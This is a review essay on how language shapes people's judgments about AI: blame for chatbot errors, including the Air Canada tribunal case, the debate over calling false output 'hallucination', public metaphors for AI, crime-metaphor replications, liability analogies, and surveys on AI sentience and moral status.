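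Such shifts may also occur when participants rate each party on a separate scale and the ratings do not have to add up to a fixed total. When the story mentioned the developer, ratings of the user fell, even though in one version the user had also left the AI unsupervised. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. These comparisons are between experiments with different participants, so part of the fall may have other causes. They still suggest that a writer can make a user seem less to blame by mentioning the developer or describing the AI's components.

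The evidence that companies escape blame is weaker. It rests mainly on Joo's results, which come from dividing a fixed total of blame, and on Petersen and Almor's inconsistent statistics. A fixed total can be realistic, since a jury dividing damages among several defendants must assign less to one to assign more to another. But a chatbot has no money and cannot be a defendant, so any share of the damages assigned to it would go unpaid.

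### The Air Canada chatbot

A Canadian tribunal has dealt with almost exactly this argument. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its answer, a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow such claims after the trip. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

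Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it had to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

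Rivers did not have to decide what the chatbot knew or intended, because the legal question was about the company's care. Even the word "agent" would not normally have helped the airline, because the law often holds people liable for what agents do on their behalf. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and a jury might be easier to influence than a lawyer writing a reasoned judgment. *Forbes* called the dispute a "lying AI chatbot case" in a headline that began with what Air Canada had lost. A reader could accept that the chatbot had lied and still think that the airline should pay.

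## What does calling an error a hallucination do?

*Forbes* called the Air Canada dispute a "lying AI chatbot case", but the usual word for a chatbot's false answer is "hallucination". A liar knows the truth and hides it, while someone who hallucinates is mistaken and is rarely blamed for it. Doctors, philosophers and journalists have criticized the word "hallucination" for different reasons, and several want to replace it.

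### From sharper faces to false answers

Computer scientists have used "hallucination" since at least 1982. Pearson read the early papers for *Why "Hallucination"?* (2024) and found two different meanings. In a 1982 report on summarizing English texts, John Tait used "the hallucination of matches" for a flaw in a program called FRUMP, which could find what it expected in a text regardless of what the text contained. He doubted that a system was robust if it could get a text completely wrong without any sign of difficulty, and he did not treat the flaw as a rare slip in a good program.

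In image processing, engineers wanted hallucination. Eric Mjolsness's 1985 thesis proposed a network for cleaning up fingerprint images. He gave the name hallucination to its first stage, which produced clean, fingerprint-like patterns from random input. Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade's 1999 paper "Hallucinating Faces" described a way to sharpen blurry pictures of faces. To enlarge a picture from 16 × 16 pixels to 64 × 64, for example, a program has to produce 4,096 pixels from 256, so most of the detail has to come from what it has learned from other faces. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* explains that this invented detail was a positive feature because face recognition needed sharp images and often had only poor ones.

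The word later became a common term for unwanted text. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post that models could "hallucinate" plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs. In 2018, researchers working with Google used it for machine translations that had little to do with the original sentence. By 2020, researchers on automatic summarization were using it for content that the source document did not support. In that sense, even a true statement can be a hallucination, such as a politician's correct birth year in a summary of an article that did not include it.

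According to *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024), OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cited the summarization research and defined hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources". But people often ask a chatbot questions without giving it a source document to check the answer against. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, "hallucination" came to mean almost any false statement by a chatbot. Cambridge Dictionary made "hallucinate" its word of the year for 2023.

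*Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that the term has been attributed to the journalist Kevin Roose, who used it in a *New York Times* article about Bing's chatbot on February 16, 2023. Roose may have helped popularize the word, but Tait had used it 41 years earlier. Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence "hallucinates"* traces it back further, to models of biological neurons in the 1970s.

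The date matters because some critics suspect that companies chose the word to make their products' failures sound mysterious. Pearson, who is sympathetic to these critics, points out that a word's usefulness to marketers today doesn't show that anyone coined it for that purpose.

### Does the word imply perception?

A person who hallucinates sees or hears something that isn't there. The scholars Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu point out in *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating, It's Bullshitting* (Undark, 2023) that a language model has no sense impressions. Pantsar and Fabry add that producing a sentence is an action, so a false sentence would be a poor match for a hallucination even if the system had senses. The comparison could also lead people to the wrong remedy, since someone who thinks a chatbot misperceived its sources may expect better sources to fix the problem.

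*Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) contains the reply that the word misleads if people take it too literally, but that it describes the output, not a mental process. Readers may treat it as plain jargon, as they do "memory". In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) keeps the word for plausible output that contains false or made-up information, and states that the system has no beliefs or intent.

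Not everyone knows the jargon, though. In the survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some participants didn't know about the problem until they saw an example. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Specialists also disagree about what "hallucination" means. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) lists dozens of definitions, including a confident response that lacks justification in the training data. A correct guess would count as a hallucination under that definition, but not under others that require the answer to be wrong.

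In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) regard the reply that "hallucination" is just jargon as part of the problem. The word is one of their examples of glosslighting, since researchers can fall back on its technical meaning of random error. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its GPT-4 report that the word may suggest human qualities, but kept using it. This does not show that ordinary readers picture a machine with senses. Pantsar and Fabry say only that there is a risk that some people will miss the metaphor.

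The objection is also weaker for systems that process images. If a model describes a photo of an empty table and mentions a cup, comparing the mistake to seeing things is fairly natural.

### Does it suggest a mind that is normally right?

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater make a separate objection in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. They argue that "hallucination" wrongly implies that the system has a reliable connection to the facts, which has briefly failed. Macbeth's eyesight fails when he sees a floating dagger, but it usually shows him what is there, whereas ChatGPT, they write, "never tries to represent the world".

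On many subjects, a reader may still be right to infer that a chatbot is usually correct. Shao cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6 percent of its academic references when asked about science with a broad consensus. Many chatbots also now search the web before answering, which connects their answers to outside sources, though not always good ones. In February 2025, for example, Google's AI Overview repeated an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers.

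A railway timetable is usually right even though it can't see trains, so a chatbot's reliability is not evidence that it perceives anything. People who think of a chatbot as an observer that normally sees clearly may expect it to be equally reliable on every subject. For example, someone who finds it accurate on basic chemistry may then trust it on obscure court cases, where it could be much less accurate.

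### Are false answers exceptions?

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which words are likely to come next and picking one. It uses the same procedure whether the resulting sentence is true or false. Undark's essay therefore denies that hallucinations are malfunctions. A chatbot that puts the population of Mars at 2.5 billion is producing a plausible response, as its makers designed it to do. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) adds that "hallucination" is a judgment a person makes about the output afterwards.

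That is true, but it doesn't make the distinction useless. Weather forecasters use the same models for their good and bad forecasts, and people still need to talk about the bad ones. On the podcast AI lab by information labs, the writer Nate Angell similarly defends having a separate word for incorrect output "rather than dumping all its outputs into one big undifferentiated basket".

Some false answers also differ measurably from true ones. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked a model which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D, although the instructions were identical. Their method asks the same question repeatedly, groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely the meanings vary. In its simplest form,

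Semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers with meaning i. If six of ten answers are G12C and four are G12D, the entropy is 0.67. If all ten agree, it is 0. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

But a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time and also score 0. Farquhar and colleagues think it is unhelpful to call both kinds of mistake hallucinations. Their result suggests a different objection to the word, which is that it covers errors with different causes and remedies.

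### Does it stigmatize patients?

The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and his colleague Kristoffer Nielbo call "hallucination" an imprecise and potentially stigmatizing metaphor, according to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*. They prefer names for specific faults, such as "non sequitur" or "hasty generalization". Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, also worry about people who experience hallucinations, and suggest "AI misinformation" instead. When Joseph Thornton raised the issue in a medical journal, Teva Brender, the doctor he was criticizing, agreed that the profession should abandon the word.

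One reply is that hallucinations also occur outside mental illness, for example in bereavement, as Pantsar and Fabry note. Everyday use of the word for chatbots might even weaken its association with illness. Nobody in this exchange measured attitudes toward patients, so the harm is possible but unproven.

Treating the word as jargon doesn't fully answer this objection. A reader may know that a chatbot has no senses and still come to associate hallucinating with talking nonsense. Doctors can also easily avoid the word, so they may reasonably do so without waiting for proof.

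### One false citation, six descriptions

*Contrasting AI and Human Hallucinations* (Roscoe, 2025) recounts a man's lawsuit against the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart. In 2023, his side cited *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of several precedents that ChatGPT had made up. The table describes this citation in six ways. The implications are based on the words' ordinary meanings and on arguments about them, not on tests on readers.

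| Wording | Mind implied | Intent implied | Who seems to be at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The chatbot hallucinated the case" | One that perceives | None | Nobody, as with an illness |
| "The chatbot confabulated the case" | One that remembers and believes | None | Nobody, as with an illness |
| "The case was chatbot bullshit" | One that could care about truth but doesn't | Possibly to impress | Whoever produced or passed on the text |
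| "The case was a mirage" | Only the reader's | None | Perhaps the reader who didn't check |
| "The chatbot fabricated the case" | One that invents things | Often to deceive | The chatbot |
| "The case was an error in the chatbot's output" | None | None | Open |

Confabulation means producing a false memory without meaning to deceive anyone. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) use the change from "hallucination" to "confabulation" to show how a new metaphor can improve understanding. "Confabulation" fits an invented citation better, because the chatbot fills a gap with something plausible. Brender objected that defining a word by the absence of intent still raises the question of intent. This objection seems weak, since denying an intention doesn't attribute one. Pantsar and Fabry object more convincingly that people who confabulate seem to remember events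 from their own past, and a chatbot has no such past. Confabulation is also a symptom of dementia and other disorders, so the word does not avoid the problem of stigma, although fewer people know it.

"Bullshit" here has the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's meaning of speech made without caring whether it is true, unlike lying, where the speaker cares about the truth in order to hide it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish hard bullshit, whose speaker intends to mislead the audience about his aims, from soft bullshit, which requires no such intention. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. Pantsar and Fabry reply that even soft bullshit requires a speaker with an agenda, and that ChatGPT has none. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* also rejects the label, though it calls ChatGPT far from perfect.

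Hicks and his coauthors want a word that doesn't shift blame from the people who make and use chatbots. "Bullshit" may meet that aim when it describes the text, but "ChatGPT is a bullshitter" shifts blame to the program again. The word also applies to true output. If the chatbot had cited a real case, that citation would have been bullshit too, so a lawyer couldn't use the word to say which citations to delete.

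Anna Mills, a writing instructor, and Angell propose "mirage". The case made for the word on The Tech Humanist Show is that it encourages critical thinking and doesn't make the technology seem almost sentient. A mirage fools a healthy observer, so the metaphor attributes the mistaken perception to the person instead of the machine. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who sees water on a hot road is misreading real light, while the lawyer correctly read a false citation.

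"Fabrication" makes clear that the case was made up, which "error" does not. But fabricating evidence normally means faking it on purpose, so "the chatbot fabricated the case" may suggest more intent than "hallucinated" does. "The citation was fabricated" leaves out who did it, so a reader could suspect the lawyer. The judge fined the lawyers $5,000 even though the chatbot had invented the case.

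Pantsar and Fabry see no need for a mental metaphor and suggest descriptions such as "factually incorrect". These don't attribute mental states to the machine, but they could make a made-up court case sound like the same kind of error as a wrong date. "The chatbot's answer cited a case that does not exist" is longer than any of the six descriptions but clearer about what went wrong.

### Has anyone tested the word?

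No published experiment seems to have changed only the word "hallucination" and measured the effect on trust, blame or perceived mind. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) comes close, finding that participants were more willing to use a chatbot again after a factual error than after a hallucination (p = 0.0016). But participants were reacting to different mistakes, not to different names for the same mistake, so the study can't isolate the word's effect.

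Researchers have tested warnings about false output more often. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 Americans each rated the accuracy of 18 ChatGPT answers from 1 to 5. Six answers were correct, six contained minor falsehoods and six contained major ones. For example, the sun seen from space was white in the correct version, "pale violet" in the version with a minor falsehood and "neon green" in the version with a major one. For 212 participants, each answer came with the notice "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

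| Type of answer | Rated accuracy without warning | Rated accuracy with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor falsehood | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major falsehood | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning made people more skeptical of false answers without significantly affecting their ratings of correct ones (p = 0.008 for the interaction). It also led to more dislikes but had no significant effect on likes or shares. Its effects were small compared with the 1.4-point gap between correct answers and major falsehoods when there was no warning.

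Nahar and colleagues' study is useful evidence about warnings, but its notice did not contain the word "hallucination", and the control group saw no notice. The study therefore tested whether extra information helps, not whether one name for an error works differently from another. The researchers call the false answers hallucinations, though they got them by instructing ChatGPT to make things up as part of a game. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists further experiments with warnings, explanations and descriptions of a system's accuracy, which also give people information about the system or its answers.

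An experiment could test the word's effect by describing the same mistake in two ways. Participants would read that a chatbot's answer to a lawyer contained either "a hallucination" or "an error", and then see the invented citation. Half of each group would also read that the word is simply the industry's term for false output. All participants would then rate the chatbot's capacity to perceive, think and feel, estimate how many of its next 100 answers would be false, and separately rate the responsibility of the chatbot, its maker and the lawyer.

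If the word implies perception, "hallucination" should raise ratings of the chatbot's mind. If it makes errors seem exceptional, people should expect fewer of them in the next 100 answers. If readers already take it as plain jargon, the two words should give similar results, with or without the definition. The study would need about 3,100 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.2 standard deviations in the word's effect when the definition is added. Researchers should use several mistakes, in case a single example, such as the invented court case, is unusual. They could also add groups for "confabulation", "fabrication" and the other replacements.

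The stigma objection needs a different test, because the people at risk are patients. Researchers could give participants a series of chatbot articles that use either "hallucination" or "error", then ask them some weeks later how willing they would be to work with someone who hears voices.

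## Which metaphors do people use for AI, and do metaphors change judgments?

Specialists chose "hallucination" as a metaphor for one kind of error. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked members of the American public for their own metaphors for AI as a whole. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited 12,933 people from Prolific, about a thousand a month in 12 of those 16 months, and had them complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". After removing unusable answers, including some that closely resembled ChatGPT's, they had 11,790 metaphors.

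The researchers used software to group similar answers, then merged these by hand into 20 groups. No single metaphor dominates. The table shows the most common metaphors and some rarer ones.

| AI is like a... | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear trend |
| Brain | 10% | No clear trend |
| Search engine | 9% | Less common |
| Assistant | 8% | More common |
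| Robot | 8% | More common |
| Computer | 7% | Less common |
| Child | 4% | More common |
| Teacher | 3% | More common |
| Friend | 2% | More common |
| God | 1% | More common |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear trend |

Cheng and colleagues counted a metaphor as human-like if it scored above zero on AnthroScore, the pronoun-based measure from Cheng's earlier work. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent in relative terms. For example, a rise from 30 to about 40 in every 100 would be an increase of this size.

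They also scored each metaphor from −1 to 1 for warmth and for competence, by comparing its meaning with lists of words people use to describe friendly or capable characters. Average warmth rose by 41 percent and average competence fell by 8 percent. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting values, since a rise from 0.05 to 0.07 would count as 40 percent. Some individual scores are also odd, such as the warm scores for "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears".

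Making Science Public concludes that people are humanizing AI more, but not necessarily because they think it is getting more capable. But the competence score may have fallen because people switched metaphors. "Computer", "synthesizer" and "search engine" were among the four metaphors with the highest competence scores, and all three became less common. Someone who stopped calling AI a computer and started calling it a friend would lower the average without changing their mind about what AI can do.

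The survey ended more than two years ago, and there is little later data. *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*, from 2026, reports metaphors for generative AI from 332 students with an average age of 15.6. Books and libraries were the most common at 18.4 percent, followed by brains and wise people (17.8), teachers (12.3) and assistants (12.0). Teachers were four times as common as in the American survey, perhaps only because students spend their days at school. The two studies also used different categories, so comparing them can't show a trend.

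### Do people trust AI because of their metaphors?

After giving their metaphor, participants in the American survey rated how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI tools and the date together explained 12 percent of the variance in trust and 10 percent in willingness to adopt AI. Which of the 20 metaphors a person had chosen explained only another 3 percentage points for trust and 2 for willingness. The scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence added another 6 and 5 points, for totals of 21 and 18 percent.

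The paper also states that metaphors and scores together explain 75 percent more of the variance in trust than the other variables alone. This is the same increase, from 12 to 21 percent, but it sounds much larger than 9 percentage points.

These modest figures do not show that metaphors cause trust. People's attitudes may well shape the metaphors they choose. A person who writes that AI is a thief because it steals artists' work has already expressed distrust, so a low trust rating from them is unsurprising. Good or bad experiences with a chatbot could also influence both the metaphor and the rating, and the survey measured AI use only roughly, by asking which tools people had heard of or tried.

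The order of the questions may also have affected the ratings. Everyone gave a metaphor first, and someone who had just written "thief" may have wanted to appear consistent when giving a rating a minute later. If so, the metaphor affected the rating, but only because the researchers had asked for one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that question order may have had an effect and that they lack causal evidence.

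Human-like metaphors also did not go with higher trust in every group. Older people and people of color used more of these metaphors than others and trusted AI more. Women and non-binary people also used more of them than men, but trusted AI less. In design experiments, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) similarly found that making a system seem more human had no uniform effect on trust (*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*).

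### Crime as a beast or a virus

Researchers have to assign a metaphor at random to find out whether it changes judgments. The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime. In Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), *Metaphors We Think With*, 485 students read a short report on rising crime in the invented city of Addison. The crime statistics were the same for everyone, but half the students read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking" in every neighborhood, while the others read that it was a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighborhood.

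The students then proposed solutions in their own words. Of those who read about a beast, 74 percent emphasized enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 percent of those who read about a virus. The rest emphasized social reforms, such as better schools. Only 3 percent of the students said the metaphor was the part of the report that influenced them most, and nearly everyone else pointed to the statistics.

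In a second experiment, the two versions differed in a single word, "beast" or "virus", and the gap was almost as large (71 against 54 percent). To test whether the word "beast" has this effect just by making people think of hunting and cages, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had other participants write a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without either metaphor. The gap disappeared, which suggests that the word has to describe crime to have an effect.

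The metaphor's position also seemed to matter. When it opened the report, 40 percent of the beast group and 22 percent of the virus group chose to investigate the police or prisons rather than schools or the economy. When it came in the last sentence, the figures were 31 and 36 percent. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next. If that is right, calling AI a "monster" in a headline should affect readers more than using the same word at the end of the article.

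### The replications

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, suspected that the rest of the report contributed to the effect. Even in the version where only one word changed, the city had been "in good shape" until its "defense systems" weakened, and readers could connect these phrases with either an animal attack or an infection. The researchers wrote a version without such phrases and added a control group that read about crime only as "a problem".

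They ran four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English. Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, the average was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". The metaphor had no significant effect in any experiment, with or without the supporting phrases. The first three experiments had only about 250 people each, too few to detect a small effect reliably.

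Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the meaning of one of the five policies, neighborhood watch programs, had changed. In 2011, people had rated these programs at 59 on a scale from 0 (social reform) to 100 (enforcement). In 2014, a new group rated them at 37. Steen and colleagues had still counted them as enforcement, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified them as reform and pooled part of the data from the largest experiment with new data, for a total of 876 people. In this analysis, enforcement was the first choice of 34.0 percent of the beast group and 29.6 percent of the virus group.

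The case for reclassifying the programs is reasonable, but the result is weak. In a simple comparison of the published counts, the gap of 4.4 points is only about one and a half standard errors. The paper reports a significant effect (p = 0.041) from a regression that includes an interaction between metaphor and sex, but that effect applies only to women, and the estimate for men is practically zero. Under the old classification, the pooled data showed a significant effect in the opposite direction, so the conclusion depends heavily on how a single policy is classified.

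Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran another experiment without that policy, in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and better education. In the beast group, 61.0 percent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent in the virus group. The published p-value of 0.039 comes from testing whether more than half of all choices matched the metaphor. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.08.

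The experiments together suggest that the metaphor may have a small effect, much smaller than the original 18 points. The published results imply a Cohen's w of about 0.17 for the first experiment, and the last came to 0.09. On this measure, 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium. An experiment would need about 1,300 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap like that between 61.0 and 53.4 percent, and most of these experiments had far fewer. Even in 2011, most readers of the virus version wanted enforcement, so the metaphor changed only the size of that majority.

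The meta-analysis *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 results from 34,783 people, which makes small effects easier to detect. Compared with non-metaphorical wording, metaphors moved beliefs and attitudes in the direction they suggested. The effect was larger for "metaphorical concepts" than for metaphorical words.

A metaphorical concept in this sense need not include any metaphorical words. For example, election news that concentrates on who is ahead in the polls counts, because it treats the election as a race. But such an article also gives readers different information from one about policies, so the larger effect of metaphorical concepts may come from the facts selected. The smaller effect of metaphorical words is therefore the better guide to what might happen when a writer calls AI a "tool" or a "brain"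 without changing the rest of the article.

Experiments may also underestimate the effects of harsher metaphors. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that the metaphors scholars analyze in political texts are typically more negative and extreme than those tested in experiments.

### One chatbot, several metaphors

Companies often use a metaphor to describe a product before people try it. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, gives the examples of Siri and Alexa as administrative assistants, the Chinese chatbot Xiaoice as a friend and the mental health chatbot Woebot as a psychotherapist. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of such metaphors by changing the metaphor while keeping the system the same.

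In the main experiment, 260 people worked with what they believed was a chatbot. Human operators typed the replies, without knowing which metaphor each participant had read. The metaphors varied in how much warmth and competence they suggested. For example, describing the chatbot as a toddler suggests much less competence than describing it as an experienced butler.

People who had read a metaphor suggesting low competence rated the chatbot more favorably after using it than those who had read one suggesting high competence, probably because both groups judged it against their expectations. Someone who expects a "toddler", for example, is pleasantly surprised when it can hold an adult conversation. A second study confirmed that the more competent the metaphor made the chatbot sound, the less willing people were to adopt it. But a third study found that people who had not yet used the chatbot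 were more eager to try one that sounded competent and warm, so metaphors that suggest high competence may attract customers who are then disappointed with the product.

This pattern could help explain why the higher job title did better in two of Yanit's three experiments. Those participants only read about the services, so they could not have been disappointed by them.

The experiment also shows why the correlations in the American survey are a poor guide to cause. In the survey, people whose own metaphors suggested more competence trusted AI more. When Khadpe and colleagues assigned the metaphors, those that suggested more competence made people like the chatbot less. The two studies measured somewhat different attitudes, but a company that relied on the survey alone might choose a metaphor that lowers users' opinion of its product.

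The result may not apply to every real product. People wrote the chatbot's replies, so it performed as well as a human and could easily seem better than a toddler. A system that made frequent mistakes might confirm low expectations instead of exceeding them. Both metaphors in the example are also human, so we can learn little from them about whether people would react differently to a "butler" and a "search engine".

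### Metaphors in AI law

Metaphors matter in law because lawyers often deal with a new technology by asking which familiar thing it most resembles. In *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects 55 analogies for AI and notes what each emphasizes. Calling AI a tool draws attention to reliability and engineering, while calling it an agent highlights its goals and incentives, and the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to do what you want.

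One of Maas's examples concerns Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act. As The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* explains, this 1996 law protects websites from liability for illegal content that others created. If a court likens a chatbot to a search engine, the company behind it may share this protection. If the court decides that the chatbot creates content of its own, the company could be liable for what it writes. Maas points out that treating chatbots as content creators could make many of them much less profitable, because they sometimes invent facts.

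Similarly, comparing AI to a tool can lead to a different liability rule than comparing it to an agent. Suppose a property company uses an AI system to answer tenants' questions. A tenant gets an answer that a faulty gas heater is safe, and the fumes injure her.

If the system is a tool, the natural question is whether people made and used it properly. The property company would have to pay only if the tenant showed that it had been careless in choosing, testing or supervising the system, and the developer only if the tenant showed that it had supplied a defective product. This is close to how the Canadian tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot.

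If the system is an agent, the nearest comparison is an employee. Under the common law, an employer generally has to pay for harm that employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them well. A matching rule would make the company pay whenever its system, while doing its assigned job, gives advice that would have been careless coming from an employee. The tenant could win without knowing how the company tested the system.

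In this case, the more human comparison is worse for the company. Critics of human metaphors usually fear the opposite. Making Science Public describes a 2025 paper on radiology by Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch, who argue that words such as "assistant" and "ally" shift responsibility away from the radiologist, while "tool" keeps it there. That may still be true of how people think about blame, but a lawyer who seriously compares the system to an employee also has to accept the rules on employers' liability. The company could then argue instead that the system had acted outside its job, as employers sometimes do when an employee causes harm on a private errand.

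All of this is an argument about what lawyers could infer from a comparison, without measurements of what they do infer. A legislature could also adopt either rule without using a metaphor. Maas cites the 2011 crime experiment as evidence that metaphors affect policy preferences, but the later results make that experiment weaker evidence than it once seemed.

His historical examples are suggestive but hard to interpret. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigns against American ideas attacked cybernetics as a "bourgeois pseudoscience", and Soviet scientists came to treat computers as "tools to think with" rather than thinking machines. They concentrated on managing large, complex systems instead of imitating human thought. The metaphor may have influenced this choice, but the politics behind it could have had the same effect without the metaphor.

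Recent research on AI policy has mostly examined documents. Making Science Public reports that studies of the EU's AI Act found bland metaphors such as "journey" and "tool", while UNESCO's guidance on AI in education describes systems that "think" and act as a "coach" or "partner". Maas cites a finding that policymakers tend to define AI by comparing it with human performance, while researchers more often define it by its technical functions. These studies show which words officials use. To show that the words affect the rules, researchers would have to give officials the same proposal with different metaphors and compare their decisions.

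## Does wording affect whether people think AI can feel or has moral status?

"Friend" and "child" both became more common as metaphors for AI in the American survey. A friend has feelings and a child can be wronged, but someone who calls AI a friend may only mean that it is pleasant to talk to. Caring about AI for its own sake involves further beliefs, which ordinary words often fail to distinguish.

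"The car decided to brake" describes what a system does, while "The chatbot suffers when users insult it" describes what it feels. "The chatbot deserves an apology" implies that users can wrong the chatbot and therefore that it has moral status. A person can accept the sentence about the car and reject the other two. Many people also think that fish feel pain without thinking that anglers owe them much. Even "deserves" can be ambiguous, since a painting deserves careful handling only for the sake of the people who enjoy it.

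Freire and colleagues point out that a system can be credited with competence or agency without being credited with experiences or a welfare of its own. People mostly make this distinction when they rate ChatGPT. In 2024, Colombatto and colleagues had 410 Americans rate its capacity for 20 mental states from 1 to 100. The average was 59 for states related to intelligence, which included deciding, and 12 for states related to experience. A journalist who writes that ChatGPT "decides" is therefore saying something many readers already partly accept, while writing that it "suffers" contradicts what most of them believe.

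The two kinds of judgment also differ when people compare particular products. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a self-driving Tesla had the highest rating among the AIs for moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong, close to that of a chimpanzee. Jennie, a robot puppy, had the highest rating among the AIs for moral patiency, the capacity to be wronged, but people still rated it and every other AI below an ant.

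### How many people think AI is sentient?

The Sentience Institute, an American nonprofit, has surveyed the US public since 2021 about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. The table compares the first survey with the newest, for which the institute questioned 1,344 adults in November 2026. The recent figures come from the institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026).

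| View | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some current AIs are sentient | 18% | 17% |
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% | 64% |
| Sentient AIs should have welfare standards | 59% | 51% |
| Governments should ban the development of sentient AI | 58% | 69% |

Daily chatbot use became common between 2021 and 2026, but the share of people who think sentient AI already exists did not change. People saw more emotion in AI in 2023 than in 2021, but that increase had disappeared by 2026.

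Concern for sentient AIs fell by much more than chance would explain. Janet Pauketat, who led the surveys, thinks people are reacting against sentient AIs "as if they were already here". The same words may also bring different things to mind than they used to. Someone asked about sentient AI may have pictured a film robot in 2021 and the chatbot that drafts their emails in 2026. If so, part of the decline comes from a change in what people imagine rather than in their principles, but the surveys cannot separate the two.

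The 64 percent were judging AIs that the question described as sentient, so they don't necessarily think that ChatGPT deserves respect. People could also support a ban because they think it would be cruel to build a machine that can suffer, rather than out of hostility to AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them want both respect for sentient AIs and a ban on making any.

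More people think sentient AI is possible than think it exists. In the 2024 survey, 35 percent called it possible, 25 percent called it impossible and 40 percent were not sure.

Survey results also depend on who answers. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) asked the 2024 questions of a nationally representative sample and of 1,510 people from Prolific, the website that supplied participants for many of the experiments on AI wording. On Prolific, 11 percent thought that sentient AI exists, compared with 17 percent in the national sample, and 57 percent supported a ban, compared with 66 percent. The Prolific group also expressed less moral concern for AI. Differences in traits such as age, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4 percent of that gap, so researchers can't correct it just by reweighting their participants. A wording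 effect found on Prolific might still hold for everyone else, but the starting level of concern probably differs.

### How the question changes the answer

The Sentience Institute's questions mostly refer to "robots/AIs", so we can't tell from them whether people feel differently about robots and AIs. There is reason to expect that they do, since "artificial intelligence" scored higher than "robot" on a set of human qualities that included emotions in Langer and colleagues' experiment with ten labels. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, ratings of moral patiency were highest for Jennie and lowest for the Roomba vacuum cleaner, though these are different machines rather than different names for the same one.

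"Digital mind", a term many researchers in this field use, goes further than any of these nouns because it already grants the system a mind. Asking whether a digital mind deserves protection therefore partly assumes the answer. No published survey seems to have randomly varied whether the same question about moral treatment uses "AI", "robot", "chatbot" or "digital mind", so the size of the effect is unknown.

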